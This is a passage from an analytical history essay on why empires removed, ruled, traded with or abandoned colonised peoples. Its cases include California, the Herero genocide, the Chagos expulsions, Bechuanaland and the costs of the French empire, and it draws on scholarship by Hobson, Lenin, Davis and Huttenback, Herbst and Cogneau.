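When the United States took California from Mexico, employers there already depended on Native workers. Mexican ranchers used them as cowhands and field labourers, often forcing them to work. The gold rush, which began in 1848, also relied on Native labour at first. Colonel Richard Mason, the military governor, reported that summer that about 4,000 people were mining, more than half of them Native. Many worked for ranchers who had moved their labourers to the rivers.

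The non-Native population then rose from perhaps 15,000 in 1848 to more than 200,000 in 1852. Most newcomers mined for themselves and saw Native miners as competitors and Native villages as obstacles, so L collapsed just as R soared. In January 1851 Governor Peter Burnett told the legislature to expect "a war of extermination" until the Indians were extinct. The state raised militia expeditions against them, and Congress later repaid much of the expense, so the men who wanted the land cleared paid only a small part of D.

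The historian Benjamin Madley estimates that California's Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1870. Disease, hunger and forced removal caused many of the deaths. By his count, settlers, militias and soldiers killed roughly 9,500 to 16,000 Native people by 1873.

Some employers still wanted Native labour. An 1850 state law allowed settlers to take custody of Native children and to hire Native people convicted of vagrancy. In Los Angeles, officials arrested Native people for drunkenness and auctioned their labour by the week. The worst massacres took place further north, where miners and ranchers wanted the valleys and could hire other workers. This fits Wright's account fairly well, but demand for labour also encouraged some of the killing. Kidnappers in the north murdered parents to sell their children as servants. The Los Angeles auctions also helped ruin the Native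 community there, since employers often paid in alcohol and could buy the same people's labour again the following week.

### The Herero in 1904

In German South West Africa, now Namibia, colonial officials wanted the people as well as the land. The Herero were cattle herders who had been losing land and animals to German settlers and traders. They rebelled in January 1904 and killed more than a hundred settlers. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, meant to defeat them and then negotiate. He wrote that destroying them would be a serious economic mistake, because the colony needed them to raise cattle and above all as labourers.

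Berlin gave the command to General Lothar von Trotha, who answered to the emperor and the general staff in military matters, not to the colonial department. After a battle at the Waterberg plateau in August, his troops drove the Herero into the Omaheke desert and kept them from the waterholes. On 2 October he proclaimed that his men would shoot every Herero man they found within German borders and drive out the women and children or fire on them.

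Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow asked the emperor to cancel the proclamation, arguing that it was un-Christian and would damage the colony's economy and Germany's reputation abroad. The emperor gave way in December, when tens of thousands of Herero were probably already dead. The army put the survivors in camps, which also held Nama people from the south, and made them work on railways and harbours. By the army's own figures, nearly half the prisoners died in the camps between late 1904 and early 1907. Estimates of the Herero population before the war vary widely around 80,000, and a count in 1911 found about 15,000. German farmers soon complained that they could not find enough workers.

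The killing made no economic sense for the colony. L was high, and a government weighing labour against the cost of ruling would have done what Leutwein proposed. But Trotha's task was to win the war, and he was not responsible for finding labour afterwards. The historian Isabel Hull argues that the killing grew mainly out of the German army's usual way of fighting, which aimed at the complete destruction of the enemy. The accounting treats a strong power as one actor, so it leaves out who controlled the soldiers, which mattered most here. Usefulness also gave the survivors little protection in the camps. Officers wanted their labour but fed and housed them so badly that many died.

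### The Chagos islanders

The people of the Chagos Archipelago, in the middle of the Indian Ocean, descended mainly from enslaved Africans and indentured workers, and they lived by working on coconut plantations. In the 1960s the United States wanted a military base on Diego Garcia, the largest island, with nobody living nearby. Britain separated the archipelago from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent, and in return the United States gave it a discount of up to $14 million on Polaris missiles. Britain then bought the plantations and closed them.

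Britain expelled about 1,500 people between 1968 and 1973, according to Douet (2026), in *Il paradiso può attendere*, a report for *Le Monde* that the Italian magazine *Internazionale* republished. Britain needed almost no force, and few people died violently. Officials let supplies run down and refused to let islanders who had travelled to Mauritius come home. Ships took away the rest.

The islanders' presence was itself the problem, though governing 1,500 people would have cost so little that C looks too small to explain the decision. The Americans feared that a settled population might one day make political demands near the base. British officials also wanted to tell the United Nations that the islands had no permanent inhabitants, who would have had a claim to govern themselves. D was smaller still, because the islanders had no army, no vote in Britain and no journalists among them.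 Britain paid Mauritius £650,000 for their resettlement in 1973 and about £4 million more in 1982.

Most of the cost came later. Islanders won a case in the High Court in London in 2000, but the government blocked their return with new orders in 2004. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain had unlawfully separated the islands from Mauritius. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty to hand the archipelago to Mauritius and lease back Diego Garcia for 99 years, at an average of about £101 million a year. Mauritius could resettle people on the outer islands but not on Diego Garcia. The lease payments would go to Mauritius, which had a legal claim to the islands, and a separate £40 million trust fund would support the islanders.

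The treaty has not taken effect. The United States withdrew its support during disputes with Britain over Greenland and over British limits on using the base to attack Iran (Institute for Security Studies, *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?*, 2026). Britain suspended the handover in April 2026, and in September its defence secretary, Wes Streeting, acknowledged that the handover could not go ahead without American backing. By mid-November, according to Le Mauricien's *Chagos Deal* (2026), Mauritius and Britain had tacitly agreed that they needed a clear timetable for returning the islands.

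Some islanders have not waited and are living on Ile du Coin, one of the outer islands. In March 2026 a judge quashed the notices ordering them to leave. The territory's Court of Appeal was due to rule on 12 November on their right to stay, according to *Chagos Court Ruling Due on Islanders' Rights* (2026) in The Rio Times. Many of the exiles may die before they can return. *UK-Mauritius Chagos sovereignty deal stalls amid fears of further delays* (2026), in the Dominican Republic Post, reports that one exile in Mauritius described scattering Chagos sand in the tomb of an elder who had hoped to die on the islands.

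### What made removal cheap or costly

Population size mattered in every case. Britain could empty the Chagos Islands with a few ships, but nobody could have done that to Java or Bengal. Populations could also shrink quickly. Epidemics killed up to nine-tenths of the native people of the Americas, so settlers often faced communities that had already lost most of their fighters and farmers. Disease therefore made displacement easier in the Americas and Australia, where it weakened native peoples, and harder in Africa, where it killed the Europeans who might have displaced Africans.

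After about 1850, European armies learned to protect their soldiers much better in the tropics, partly by using quinine against malaria. Few settlers moved to West Africa even then, which suggests that European deaths had not been the only obstacle. The region had a large population that already grew crops for export, so Europeans had more to gain by taxing and trading with its people than by settling there. Settlers did take much of the best land in the cooler highlands of Kenya and in Southern Rhodesia, but they kept Africans nearby to work it.

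Taking land was harder when the people living on it were also armed. New Zealand was the healthiest colony for British troops, and its Māori population was small by the standards of Africa or Asia. But Māori had bought muskets early and built earthworks that could withstand artillery. In the 1860s Britain and the colonial government needed well over 10,000 troops to fight a few thousand Māori. The colony still confiscated large areas of land, but it did not drive Māori out of the country. The Herero also had rifles, but not enough to match machine guns and field artillery.

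Cheaper force makes people cheaper to rule as well as to remove, so it does not always lead to removal. Johnson notes that railways let the British move troops quickly to any trouble in India, which helped a few thousand officials govern more than 300 million people. A new weapon favours removal when it cuts the cost of removing people (D) by more than it cuts the cost of ruling them (C). The same test would apply to weapons and surveillance run by AI.

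Rival powers could arm people whose land a ruler wanted and give that ruler a reason for restraint. While Britain, France and Spain competed for North America, Native nations could offer an alliance to one and threaten to join another. After the War of 1812, Britain stopped supporting them against the United States, and within about 25 years the American government had forced most of the larger south-eastern nations west of the Mississippi. Rivalry could also harm people, as it did in Chagos, where Britain removed the islanders to make way for a base the Americans wanted because of the Cold War.

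Of these consequences, bad publicity usually took the longest to arrive. Bülow worried about Germany's reputation, but only after the army had driven the Herero into the desert. Britain's reputation suffered little over Chagos until lawyers and historians published the official papers, and by then the base was decades old. Protest did come in time at Aldabra, another remote island in the Indian Ocean, where Britain planned an airfield in the 1960s. Aldabra had giant tortoises and rare birds but almost no settled population. Scientists in Britain and the United States campaigned against the plan, and the government dropped it in November 1967, when it was also cutting defence spending. Britain began removing people from Chagos the following year.

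## When trade or thin rule is enough

Unlike the Chagos islanders, most people within reach of an empire never faced removal, and many rarely saw a foreign official. Traders bought their crops and sold them cloth, while the empire's government did little except keep its rivals away. Why did empires rule some places closely, only trade with others and ignore the rest?

### Surplus goods and surplus capital

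The English economist John Hobson argued in *Imperialism, A Study* (1902) that rich countries annexed territory because of economic problems at home. In his account, factories in Britain and the United States could make more than people there could afford to buy, because wages stayed low. The rich received far more than they could spend and saved the rest, but they had little reason to invest in more factories when the existing ones could not sell all they made. The owners therefore looked abroad for customers and investments, and pressed their governments to secure both by annexing territory.

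Hobson did not think annexation paid for the country as a whole. He wrote that the tropical lands Britain had recently annexed had proved "poor and precarious markets", and that its most profitable trade was with rival industrial nations. But taxpayers bore the cost of annexation, while a few investors, bankers and arms makers made money from it and had influence over ministers. If workers at home earned more, he thought, they would buy the surplus goods and nobody would need an empire to sell them.

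Lenin, in *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism* (1917), also began with surplus capital but rejected this cure. He argued that capitalists would not use the surplus to raise living standards at home, because that would reduce their profits. They would send it to poor countries, where capital was scarce and land, labour and raw materials were cheap.

On both accounts, capitalists in rich countries needed people in poor ones as customers or cheap workers. If so, L, the gain from people's labour, taxes and purchases, would explain most annexations, and capital should have gone mainly to the places that European states annexed.

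### Where the money went

Lenin's own figures for about 1910 fit this badly. Britain, France and Germany had 140 billion marks invested abroad, 96 billion of it in Europe and the Americas. France had a large empire in Africa and Indochina, but only 8 billion of its 35 billion marks were in Asia, Africa and Australia combined. French investors preferred to lend to Russia. Lenin acknowledged that France differed from Britain, whose investments he thought were closely tied to its colonies.

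Britain is therefore the fairer test. Davis and Huttenback (1982), in *The Political Economy of British Imperialism*, studied where British capital went between 1860 and 1914 and found that the Empire was not a major recipient until the end of the period. In their later book, reviewed by Balachandran (1990) in *Imperialism*, they estimate that between a third and two-fifths of Britain's overseas investment went to the Empire. Most of this was in self-governing colonies such as Canada and Australia. India and the other dependent colonies together received about a tenth of the overseas total.

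The book also compares the profits of 482 British firms. In most industries, firms in the Empire earned more than firms at home or in foreign countries until the early 1880s. They then earned less until the first years of the twentieth century, a period that includes most of the years when Britain was annexing large parts of Africa.

Defending the Empire cost each resident of Britain a little over £1 a year. Davis and Huttenback calculated that without an empire, Britain could have saved £0.63 a head by spending as much on defence as France and Germany did. To see who had gained from the Empire, they examined the shareholder lists of 260 companies and found that the aristocracy and London businessmen had the strongest preference for shares in Empire companies. The middle classes, meanwhile, paid a disproportionate share of the taxes. Davis and Huttenback concluded that the Empire did more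 to redistribute income within Britain than to bring in money from abroad.

Offer (1993), in *The British Empire, 1870-1914*, criticises the way they derived investors' returns from company accounts and argues that British defence costs compared well with those of France and Germany. Balachandran objects that their book neglects the links between trade, investment and the flow of money back to London, so its verdict on who gained cannot be final. These are serious objections to their account of profit and loss, but they do not undermine the figures on where capital went.

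Those figures are stronger evidence against Lenin's theory than against Hobson's. Hobson expected a few investors to gain and the public to pay, which is roughly what Davis and Huttenback found. But he also thought surplus capital was the main reason for annexation, and investors put little of it into the tropical colonies Britain acquired in his lifetime. Some investors no doubt hoped for profits that never came.

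### Control without annexation

In *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953), the historians Gallagher and Robinson argued that colonies were only part of the British Empire. They pointed out that Britain occupied or annexed New Zealand, the Gold Coast, Natal, Sind, the Punjab and Hong Kong in the ten years after 1841. Historians had generally thought that Britain lost interest in empire in the mid-nineteenth century, when it believed in free trade, and regained interest after about 1880. Britain also had great influence in places it never annexed. By 1913 more than a quarter of its overseas investment was in Latin America, where it had hardly any colonies.

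Britain gained this influence partly through treaties. In 1810 Brazil agreed to charge lower duties on British goods than on goods from Portugal, its mother country. In the 1820s Britain recognised the new states of Spanish America by signing commercial treaties with them. Railways and loans followed, and Latin American landowners and merchants came to depend on exports. They used their political influence to protect the trade, so Britain seldom had to intervene. Gallagher and Robinson summed up British policy as extending control "informally if possible and formally if necessary".

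Suppose a region would yield 15 a year to a power that ruled it, and ruling it would cost 8, for a net gain of 7. If a friendly local government keeps order at its own expense, the power might get only 9 through trade but spend just 1 on consuls and gunboats, for a net gain of 8. Informal control is better as long as the local government's share of the gains, here 6, is smaller than the saving on the cost of rule, here 7. If the local government weakens and trade yields only 5, the power's net gain falls to 4 and annexation is better. Annexation is also better if a rival is about to take the region and close it to trade, because the choice is then between 7 and nothing.

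People who were in the way were not always safe under informal control. Between 1878 and 1885 the Argentine army conquered the southern grasslands from Indigenous peoples, killing or capturing thousands, and landowners took over the land to raise sheep and cattle. Demand from Britain and other export markets made that land more valuable, but Argentina paid for the conquest.

Sometimes foreign influence ruined the local government that had spared foreigners the expense of ruling directly. Foreign loans wrecked Egypt's finances in the 1870s, and Britain and France took control of the country's finances to protect the lenders. This provoked a revolt under the army officer Arabi Pasha in 1881. Britain invaded the following year, intending to restore the old government and leave, but too little of that government survived the invasion. Britain ended up governing Egypt itself, as the prime minister,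 William Gladstone, acknowledged.

Ministers were no keener to govern tropical Africa. In 1888, campaigners asked the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, to help the missions in Nyasaland, now Malawi. He replied that Britain would risk "tremendous sacrifices for a very doubtful gain". The government let private companies administer some regions at their own expense, and it recognised other countries' claims in return for promises of free trade. It annexed territory more readily once rivals threatened to shut out British merchants.

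Britain changed its mind about Bechuanaland in less than three years. At the end of 1882 the colonial secretary, Lord Derby, declared that the territory was "of no value for us" and that it did not matter whether Boers or native chiefs held it (Zins 1997, *The international context of the creation of the Bechuanaland Protectorate in 1885*). In 1884 Germany declared a protectorate over South West Africa, on Bechuanaland's western side. Boers from the Transvaal, to the east, had already set up two small republics on Tswana land. If the Germans and the Boers joined up, they would block the route north from the Cape Colony, which the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes called the Suez Canal of the colony's trade. Britain sent General Warren with an army and declared its own protectorate in 1885.

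The land and the people living on it were the same as in 1882, but R, the value of the place, had risen because of what the neighbours were doing. Historians disagree about how dangerous the neighbours were. Zins criticises Ronald Robinson and Gallagher for treating the German threat as largely imaginary, and cites the Transvaal's approaches to Berlin as evidence that it was real. Either view can explain the annexation, since the ministers of 1885 acted on what they feared.

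The term "informal empire" has been contentious since 1953, according to Attard's *Informal Empire*. Some critics think the theory greatly overstates how ready mid-Victorian ministers were to intervene abroad. Another problem is that "if necessary" can fit any outcome, since we can call any annexation necessary after it has happened. The theory is more informative when it specifies the conditions in advance. Gallagher and Robinson list several, including the territory's economic value, the strength of its government, the willingness of its rulers to cooperate and the freedom that European rivals allowed. Bechuanaland fits that list well, since the only condition that changed much between 1882 and 1885 was the behaviour of rivals.

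### The price of reaching a taxpayer

After claiming a territory, a power still had to decide how much of it to govern. In *The Challenge of State-Building in Africa*, the political scientist Jeffrey Herbst (2000) argues that every ruler of Africa, before, during and after colonial rule, has faced the difficulty of governing land that was vast, hard to cross and mostly thinly populated. In 1900 sub-Saharan Africa had about 4 people per square kilometre, compared with 38 in South Asia and 63 in Europe. Even in 1975 it was only as densely populated as Europe had been in 1500.

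Suppose an official with a few clerks and policemen costs £1,000 a year and can administer 5,000 square kilometres, and each inhabitant pays a shilling in tax. At South Asia's population density in 1900, he has 191,000 taxpayers and collects £9,550. At Africa's, he has 22,000 and collects £1,100, which barely covers his costs. In Bechuanaland, which had about 120,000 people in 1904 in an area larger than France, he would have about 1,000 taxpayers and collect about £50.

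Herbst argues that crowding in Europe led states to fight over land. To win, they had to raise taxes and soldiers everywhere, including in remote border provinces that an enemy might seize. Africa's rulers rarely had that reason to build roads and post officials far from the capital. The colonial powers did not create such a reason, because they wanted good connections with Europe more than control of the interior. By 1900, 28 of the 44 colonial capitals were on the coast. Two were outside the territories they served, with France governing Mauritania from Saint-Louis in Senegal and Britain governing Bechuanaland from Mafeking in South Africa.

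The economist James Robinson's work with Acemoglu and Johnson gives reasons to doubt that population density matters this much. *Reversal of Fortune* argues that Europeans ruled more exploitatively where people were numerous, so a government that could reach its people easily did not necessarily serve them. *An African Success Story* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson 2001) describes how Botswana's government, ruling one of the most sparsely populated countries in Africa, planned the economy in detail, spent about 40 per cent of national income and built a relatively honest and efficient civil service. A sparse population may cost more to govern, but a state with enough money and a reason to spend it can still govern well.

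Herbst's own exceptions support this. White settlers in Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, intended to stay for good and built what Herbst calls "a remarkably efficient and brutal state" that reached across the country and dispossessed many Africans. The population was sparse there too, but the settlers wanted the land. In *The Politics of State Scarcity* (2023), the political scientist Noah Nathan argues that African leaders often kept the state out of regions it could have reached because they saw little there to tax and nobody to fear. Population density therefore affects C, the cost of governing, but does not determine how much a government is willing to pay.

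### Who paid for the French empire

Cogneau, Dupraz and colleagues (2024), in *Colonialism on the Cheap*, give the most thorough estimate of how much a large empire spent on the people it governed. They collected the accounts of French ministries and colonial governments, along with records of colonial loans, for what are now 21 countries, which held about 94 per cent of the French empire's population in 1937. The figures run from 1833 to 1962 but leave out military spending during the Second World War, because too many of those records are missing.

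They separated what France spent at home on running the empire from military spending and civil subsidies. To avoid understating what the colonies received, they counted army-built roads and clinics and the benefit of below-market loans as civil subsidies. They also assumed that newly independent countries never repaid their remaining debts to the French government, although they could confirm this only for Morocco and Tunisia.

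Even on these generous assumptions, France spent an average of only 1.31 per cent of its national income on the empire. Military spending made up 82 per cent of that, and civil subsidies 13 per cent.

| Period | French spending on the empire, as a share of French national income |
|---|---|
| 1833–1869 | 0.36% |
| 1870–1919 | 0.52% |
| 1920–1939 | 0.62% |
| 1946–1962 | 3.18% |

The jump after 1946 came mostly from the wars against independence in Indochina and Algeria, although development spending also rose. Algeria, which had many French settlers, had a tenth of the empire's population in 1925 but accounted for half of the total cost over the whole period. Indochina had about 40 per cent of the population and accounted for a fifth of the cost, nearly all of it military. For most of the colonial period, the government of Indochina paid more to the French treasury than it received in civil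 subsidies.

These findings contradict an influential 1984 argument by the historian Jacques Marseille. He pointed out that most French colonies bought more from abroad than they sold, and concluded that France had covered the difference through grants, loans and investment. Cogneau and colleagues found that much of the money was French military spending in the colonies, including the forces' pay. Once they allowed for this, they found that money had flowed from the colonies to France on a scale comparable to the flow from British India to Britain.

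Their accounts do not settle whether France gained overall, because they leave out the land that settlers took and the income that settlers spent locally. In 1925, Europeans made up 9 per cent of the population of French North Africa and received about 49 per cent of its income. The accounts also leave out the taxes and forced service imposed on Africans and Asians.

Huillery (2014), in *The Black Man's Burden*, finds that French West Africa, which had few settlers, took up 0.29 per cent of French public spending, including only 0.05 per cent for its development. France supplied about 2 per cent of the colony's public revenue. Almost all the rest came from within West Africa, where the salaries of French civil servants consumed a disproportionate share of the budget.

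This helps explain why empires kept places of little use to them. If the inhabitants paid for their own administration, the home government's share of C was close to zero, and even a vague hope of minerals or a fear of rivals could justify holding on. It also left poor districts with poorly funded governments, because a region that yielded little tax had little to spend on schools or roads, and Paris did not make up the difference until the last years of the empire.

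### Useful land and the land around it

French officials in Morocco called the part that mattered to them "le Maroc utile", or useful Morocco. It ran roughly from Fez and Meknes in the north to Mogador, now Essaouira, on the Atlantic coast. According to Porte, in *La manifestation d'une rupture*, the term distinguished this area from the territory of tribes who had not submitted to French control. In 1924, twelve years after France established its protectorate, Marshal Lyautey's staff thought that between a quarter and a third of the country was still outside French control. Lyautey had tried to extend that control, but Paris kept reducing his troops and budget.

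Leaving the rest alone was cheap only as long as it stayed quiet. In 1921 Abd el-Krim led a revolt in the Rif mountains, in the Spanish zone to the north, and defeated a large Spanish army. In 1925 he attacked the French zone, where Lyautey had only five battalions ready to meet him. France eventually deployed about 150,000 men. It subdued the remaining areas by 1934, so French rulers had not dismissed these areas entirely, but they saw them primarily as a possible threat.

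In the mid-2000s the anthropologist James Ferguson described a similar division without any colonial ruler. He argued that investment in African oil and minerals goes to scattered, guarded sites and skips everything in between. Angola was his clearest case. Foreign companies there pumped oil offshore, protected their bases with private guards and brought in many of their workers from abroad. Oil output rose through most of the 1975–2002 civil war. Ferguson contrasted this with the copper towns of colonial and newly independent Zambia, where mining companies had needed a large, settled workforce and had built houses, schools and hospitals for it.

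An enclave gives a strong power most of R at very little cost. The power does not have to govern the population, and it only has to remove people from the few square kilometres it fences off. If the oil is offshore, there may be nobody to remove. The company's main payment goes to the national government, which then needs less tax from its citizens.

Northern Ghana had no such enclave, and Nathan's study describes how a century of neglect affected it. The British colonial government and the independent governments that followed it kept the state small in the north, which lacked the cocoa and gold of the south and posed little political threat. The roads around Lawra, a town in the far north-west, were so bad that people called the area "overseas" and joked about "going to Ghana" when they travelled south. In the 1980s residents still described the neglect as almost total.

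Nathan found that the state had created many of the powerful local families itself, although scholars have often assumed that a state with so little presence has little effect, and that chiefs are powerful there because the state never displaced them. To avoid paying for a proper administration, British officials picked certain families, more or less arbitrarily, to act as traditional chiefs. Those families were the first to have regular contact with the government, so when public schools arrived decades later, their children were among the first to benefit. Education led to government jobs, which brought influence over who received the next school or road. One of these families, the Karbos of Lawra, supplied chiefs from the colonial period onwards and the town's first member of parliament in 1954. In 2020 the town's sitting member was also a Karbo, and was a deputy minister for roads.

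Nathan compares this with the price of a scarce good. A single school place can raise one family above all its neighbours where the government is almost the only source of money and jobs, but it changes little in a city with many schools and employers. If the government does nothing else for decades, nobody catches up. Neglect can therefore produce a very unequal society, and it leaves most people dependent on the few who know somebody in the capital.

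### Irrelevant or held in reserve

A neglected region could still be useful if its people went elsewhere to work. At times between 1906 and the 1920s, British officials in Northern Ghana pressed chiefs to send men to the gold mines in the south. Others later went south by choice to work on cocoa farms. The north yielded little tax, but it supplied the mines and farms with cheap labour.

The South African sociologist Harold Wolpe argued in 1972 that poverty in such regions was part of what made their workers cheap. Suppose a miner needs 10 sacks of grain a year and his family needs another 30. If the family has no land, the mine has to pay at least 40 sacks' worth or the family will go hungry. If the women, children and old people can grow 30 sacks at home, the mine can pay little more than 10. The village also raises the next generation of miners and supports those too old or sick to work,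 at no cost to the company. Neglect is then profitable for the employer, provided the family keeps enough land to grow most of its food but not enough to do without the miner's wages.

Low spending alone makes it hard to tell whether a government was indifferent to a region or wanted it to supply labour. Better evidence is whether anyone pushed people out to work, for example by demanding taxes in cash, or closed off other ways of earning. Both happened in Bechuanaland. In 1899 Britain introduced a hut tax, and many men went to the South African mines to earn the money for it. In 1924 South Africa barred cattle below a minimum weight, which shut out many Tswana herders who might otherwise have paid their taxes by selling animals.

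The mines' needs also decided which districts became reserves. In 1913 South Africa stopped its mines from recruiting in the tropics, including northern Bechuanaland, because so many recruits were dying. After the gold price rose in the early 1930s, the mines wanted more men and the government relaxed the ban. Recruiters then moved into districts they had stayed out of for twenty years.

Britain's treasury gained little from these workers, but mine owners across the border gained a great deal, so it would be misleading to call the people of Bechuanaland simply unneeded or simply exploited.

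People in a labor reserve earned some wages but had no assurance that the work would last. Basutoland, another British territory bordering South Africa, sent a large proportion of its men to the same mines and kept doing so after it became independent as Lesotho in 1966. During the 1990s, about half of the Basotho miners lost their jobs as the mines cut their workforce. By then, many of their families had too little good land to live on.

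### Did light rule leave the Tswana better off?

Bechuanaland's administration was small, cheap and often poor in quality. UK Parliament's *The administration of Bechuanaland* records that when the British government asked for a small extra sum for the territory in 1889, an MP named Baumann demanded answers to three questions before Parliament voted "another shilling". According to the University of Botswana History Department, critics complained that most officials had joined through the police and thought like policemen. At independence in 1966, the country had 12 kilometres of paved road and 22 university graduates.

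Between 1965 and 1998, income per person in Botswana grew by 7.7 per cent a year, faster than in any other country. By 1998 it was nearly four times the African average. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that British neglect was part of the reason. Before colonial rule, the Tswana had institutions that let many people take part in decisions and limited what chiefs could do. Because Britain wanted little from the territory, it left those institutions largely intact. Chiefs and cattle owners kept their influence after independence and had an interest in secure property. Diamonds then brought in enough money that no group wanted to risk a fight.

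Acemoglu and colleagues call this a conjecture and say that they could not test it statistically. Diamonds alone do not fully explain Botswana's success, because Angola and Sierra Leone had diamonds too and suffered civil wars. Neglect alone does not explain it either, because Northern Ghana also had light rule and remained poor. One difference is that officials in Bechuanaland worked through chiefs who already had authority, while around Lawra they picked new ones. Another is that Botswana became a country with its own government, while Northern Ghana became a poor region of a larger country.

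*How Britain Underdeveloped Bechuanaland Protectorate* takes the opposite view of British rule. Britain left behind only 22 graduates, and its neglect meant that people went without schools and clinics for eighty years. But for most Tswana, the likely alternative was rule by white settlers, not a well-funded British administration.

Some Tswana lived where prospectors found diamonds, around what became Kimberley, just south of Bechuanaland. Britain annexed the area in 1871, and in 1878 the southern Tswana took up arms against foreign pressure on their way of life. Warren's expedition led Britain to divide the rest of the Tswana lands in 1885. The southern part became a crown colony, which Britain handed to the Cape Colony ten years later, and its people eventually lived under apartheid. People in the northern part, which Britain neglected, ended up with their own country. This is not a clean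 comparison, because the south had attracted more settlers to begin with.

The Tswana nearly came under company rule in 1895, when Britain planned to hand the northern protectorate to Rhodes's British South Africa Company, which already ruled Southern Rhodesia. Three chiefs, Khama, Sebele and Bathoen, toured Britain with the help of missionaries, speaking to church and temperance groups. The government agreed to keep their lands under the Crown in return for a strip of land for a railway and a promise to pay tax. Rhodes wanted the territory more than Britain did, and the Tswana kept their land partly because a government with little interest in it agreed to stay.

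Botswana also benefited from the late discovery of the diamonds that made it rich. De Beers geologists found the first great deposit, at Orapa, in 1967, a year after independence. If prospectors had found it in 1885, Britain would have had a strong reason to govern Bechuanaland closely, and settlers would have had a reason to come.

The San, who were among the poorest people in Botswana, benefited much less from the country's success. Acemoglu and colleagues note that critics accuse the government of treating the San ruthlessly. In 1997 and 2002 the government moved San families out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve, where their ancestors had hunted for generations, and stopped supplying water to those who wanted to stay. In 2006 Botswana's High Court ruled that the government had removed them unlawfully.

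## Leaving unprofitable territories or paying for them

When Botswana became independent in 1966, British grants covered about half of its government's running costs. Britain had governed the territory for decades on very little money, but by then it was a regular expense, and Britain left. Denmark earned almost nothing from Greenland, but it was building flats, schools and hospitals there at the time, and it still pays for nearly half of the island's public spending. Why did Britain leave one loss-making territory while Denmark kept paying for another?

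### The last years in West Africa

Before the Second World War, Britain and France expected their colonies to pay their own way. *African states and development in historical perspective* (Cogneau, Dupraz and Mesplé-Somps, 2018) uses the budgets of nine French and four British colonies in West Africa to track how spending then changed. In the French colonies, civil spending averaged 7.7 francs per head in the 1930s and 33.4 in 1955, both at 1913 prices. In the British colonies it rose from 5.3 to 19.9. Nigeria held the British average down, because it had most of the people and spent only 11 francs on each. The number of civil servants per head almost tripled between the 1930s and 1958 in the Gold Coast (now Ghana) and Côte d'Ivoire, so higher salaries do not explain the increase in spending.

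Africans paid for most of this themselves. In French West Africa, import taxes nearly tripled as a share of the value of goods between the 1920s and the 1950s, and export taxes roughly doubled. Up to the war, French West Africa had on average paid more to the French government than it received. This then reversed, and French subsidies covered more than 20 per cent of the colony's spending by 1949 and more than 30 per cent in 1952. In the British colonies the share stayed below 10 per cent. Huillery's earlier study found much smaller French subsidies in the 1950s, probably because some of the ministry budgets it relied on are missing.

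France and Britain were nearly bankrupt, but they started paying for their colonies partly because they needed them more than before. The historian Frederick Cooper notes in a review of a book by Cogneau that colonial products were almost the only goods the two countries could sell for foreign currency after the war (Cooper (2024), in *Un empire parmi des empires*). France and Britain also had fewer means of controlling the people who produced these goods. The United States and the Soviet Union both criticised colonial rule, and African workers were organising. In 1947 railwaymen across French West Africa began a strike that lasted more than five months.

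African workers in the French colonies demanded "equal pay for equal work". France had proclaimed that its colonies belonged to one French community, so an African clerk could ask why a French clerk in the same office earned more. In what Cooper calls a spiral of demands, once France had conceded equal wages, it was hard to refuse equal family allowances, paid holidays or schools.

Equality was expensive because colonial governments had set their standards for Europeans. *Fiscal Capacity and Dualism in Colonial States* (Cogneau, Dupraz and Mesplé-Somps, 2018) describes how French settlers and officials received schools, electricity and medical care at French standards while most of the population received very little. This was affordable only while few people were entitled to it. *Un empire à bas coût ?* (2026), a summary from the Paris research centre DIAL, estimates that equal public spending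 per head in France and its colonies would have needed transfers 17 to 200 times larger than the actual ones. Seventeen times the average transfer is about 3.6 per cent of French national income a year, and 200 times is more than 40 per cent. Even the lower figure is more than France spent on the whole empire, wars included, from 1946 to 1962.

France avoided this cost through a law of June 1956 that moved much of the civil service onto its African territories' own budgets. A union that wanted French salaries now had to ask African ministers, who would have to tax African farmers to pay them. The law also gave the territories universal suffrage and their elected assemblies wider powers, as *L'Afrique noire après les élections* (1957), from the business magazine L'Economie, explained. The left-wing journal Contretemps attributes the law to pressure from the war in Algeria.

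### Raymond Cartier's argument

In 1956 Raymond Cartier, a well-known reporter at *Paris Match*, toured French Africa and came back doubting that France's money was well spent there. He asked whether it would not have been better to build Lomé's new hospital and Bobo-Dioulasso's secondary school in France, in Nevers and Tarbes. He pointed out that the Netherlands had lost Indonesia and had never been so prosperous. Baripedia's *France and its empire*, a set of lecture notes, describes the attitude named after Cartier, that the colonies were a burden and France would be richer without them, as a selfish kind of disengagement.

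Economists had complained about the cost of colonies since the conquest of Algeria. According to Cogneau and colleagues, conservatives who had once supported the empire now joined in.

Cartier was right that spending on Africans had risen, but he exaggerated how much France could save by ending it. French civil spending on the colonies stayed below 1 per cent of national income even after 1945. Most of the money went to the wars in Indochina and Algeria, and cancelling hospitals would have done little to reduce that spending. The Dutch comparison is also weak, because the Netherlands prospered in the 1950s along with the rest of western Europe, including France, which still had most of its empire.

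### Cost, resistance and foreign pressure

France gave up most of its cheap colonies before its most expensive one, so current costs did not decide when it left. Algeria was by far the most expensive, and France fought to keep it until 1962. French West Africa and Togo together cost an average of 0.09 per cent of French national income, and Madagascar cost 0.04 per cent. France let almost all of its territories south of the Sahara go by 1960, mostly through negotiation, while hundreds of thousands of its soldiers were still in Algeria.

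Algeria had about a million settlers with allies in the French parliament and army, which helps explain why France stayed so long. West Africa had few settlers, and decisions there depended on the costs ministers expected. They could see what a war cost and how much equality would cost if demands for it kept escalating.

Cost and resistance are hard to separate, because resistance was a large part of the cost of ruling. Smith and Jeppesen (2017), in *Britain, France and the Decolonization of Africa*, write that by the late 1950s the costs of empire seemed to be overtaking its benefits as opposition grew. They warn against treating the end of colonial rule as inevitable, since few even then could say how long it would last or what would replace it. Cogneau (2024), in *Les colonisations à l'épreuve de la comparaison*, gives most weight to nationalism and the demand for equality. He notes that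 company owners and investors seem to have been caught by surprise. That would be odd if the colonies had simply stopped making money, because owners and investors would have been the first to notice.

The spending may have been an attempt to head off resistance. Cogneau, Dupraz and Mesplé-Somps lean towards this explanation, although they admit that the cause is hard to establish. One difficulty is that French funding continued after the empire ended. In the early 1970s, French aid still covered 5 to 15 per cent of the former colonies' public spending.

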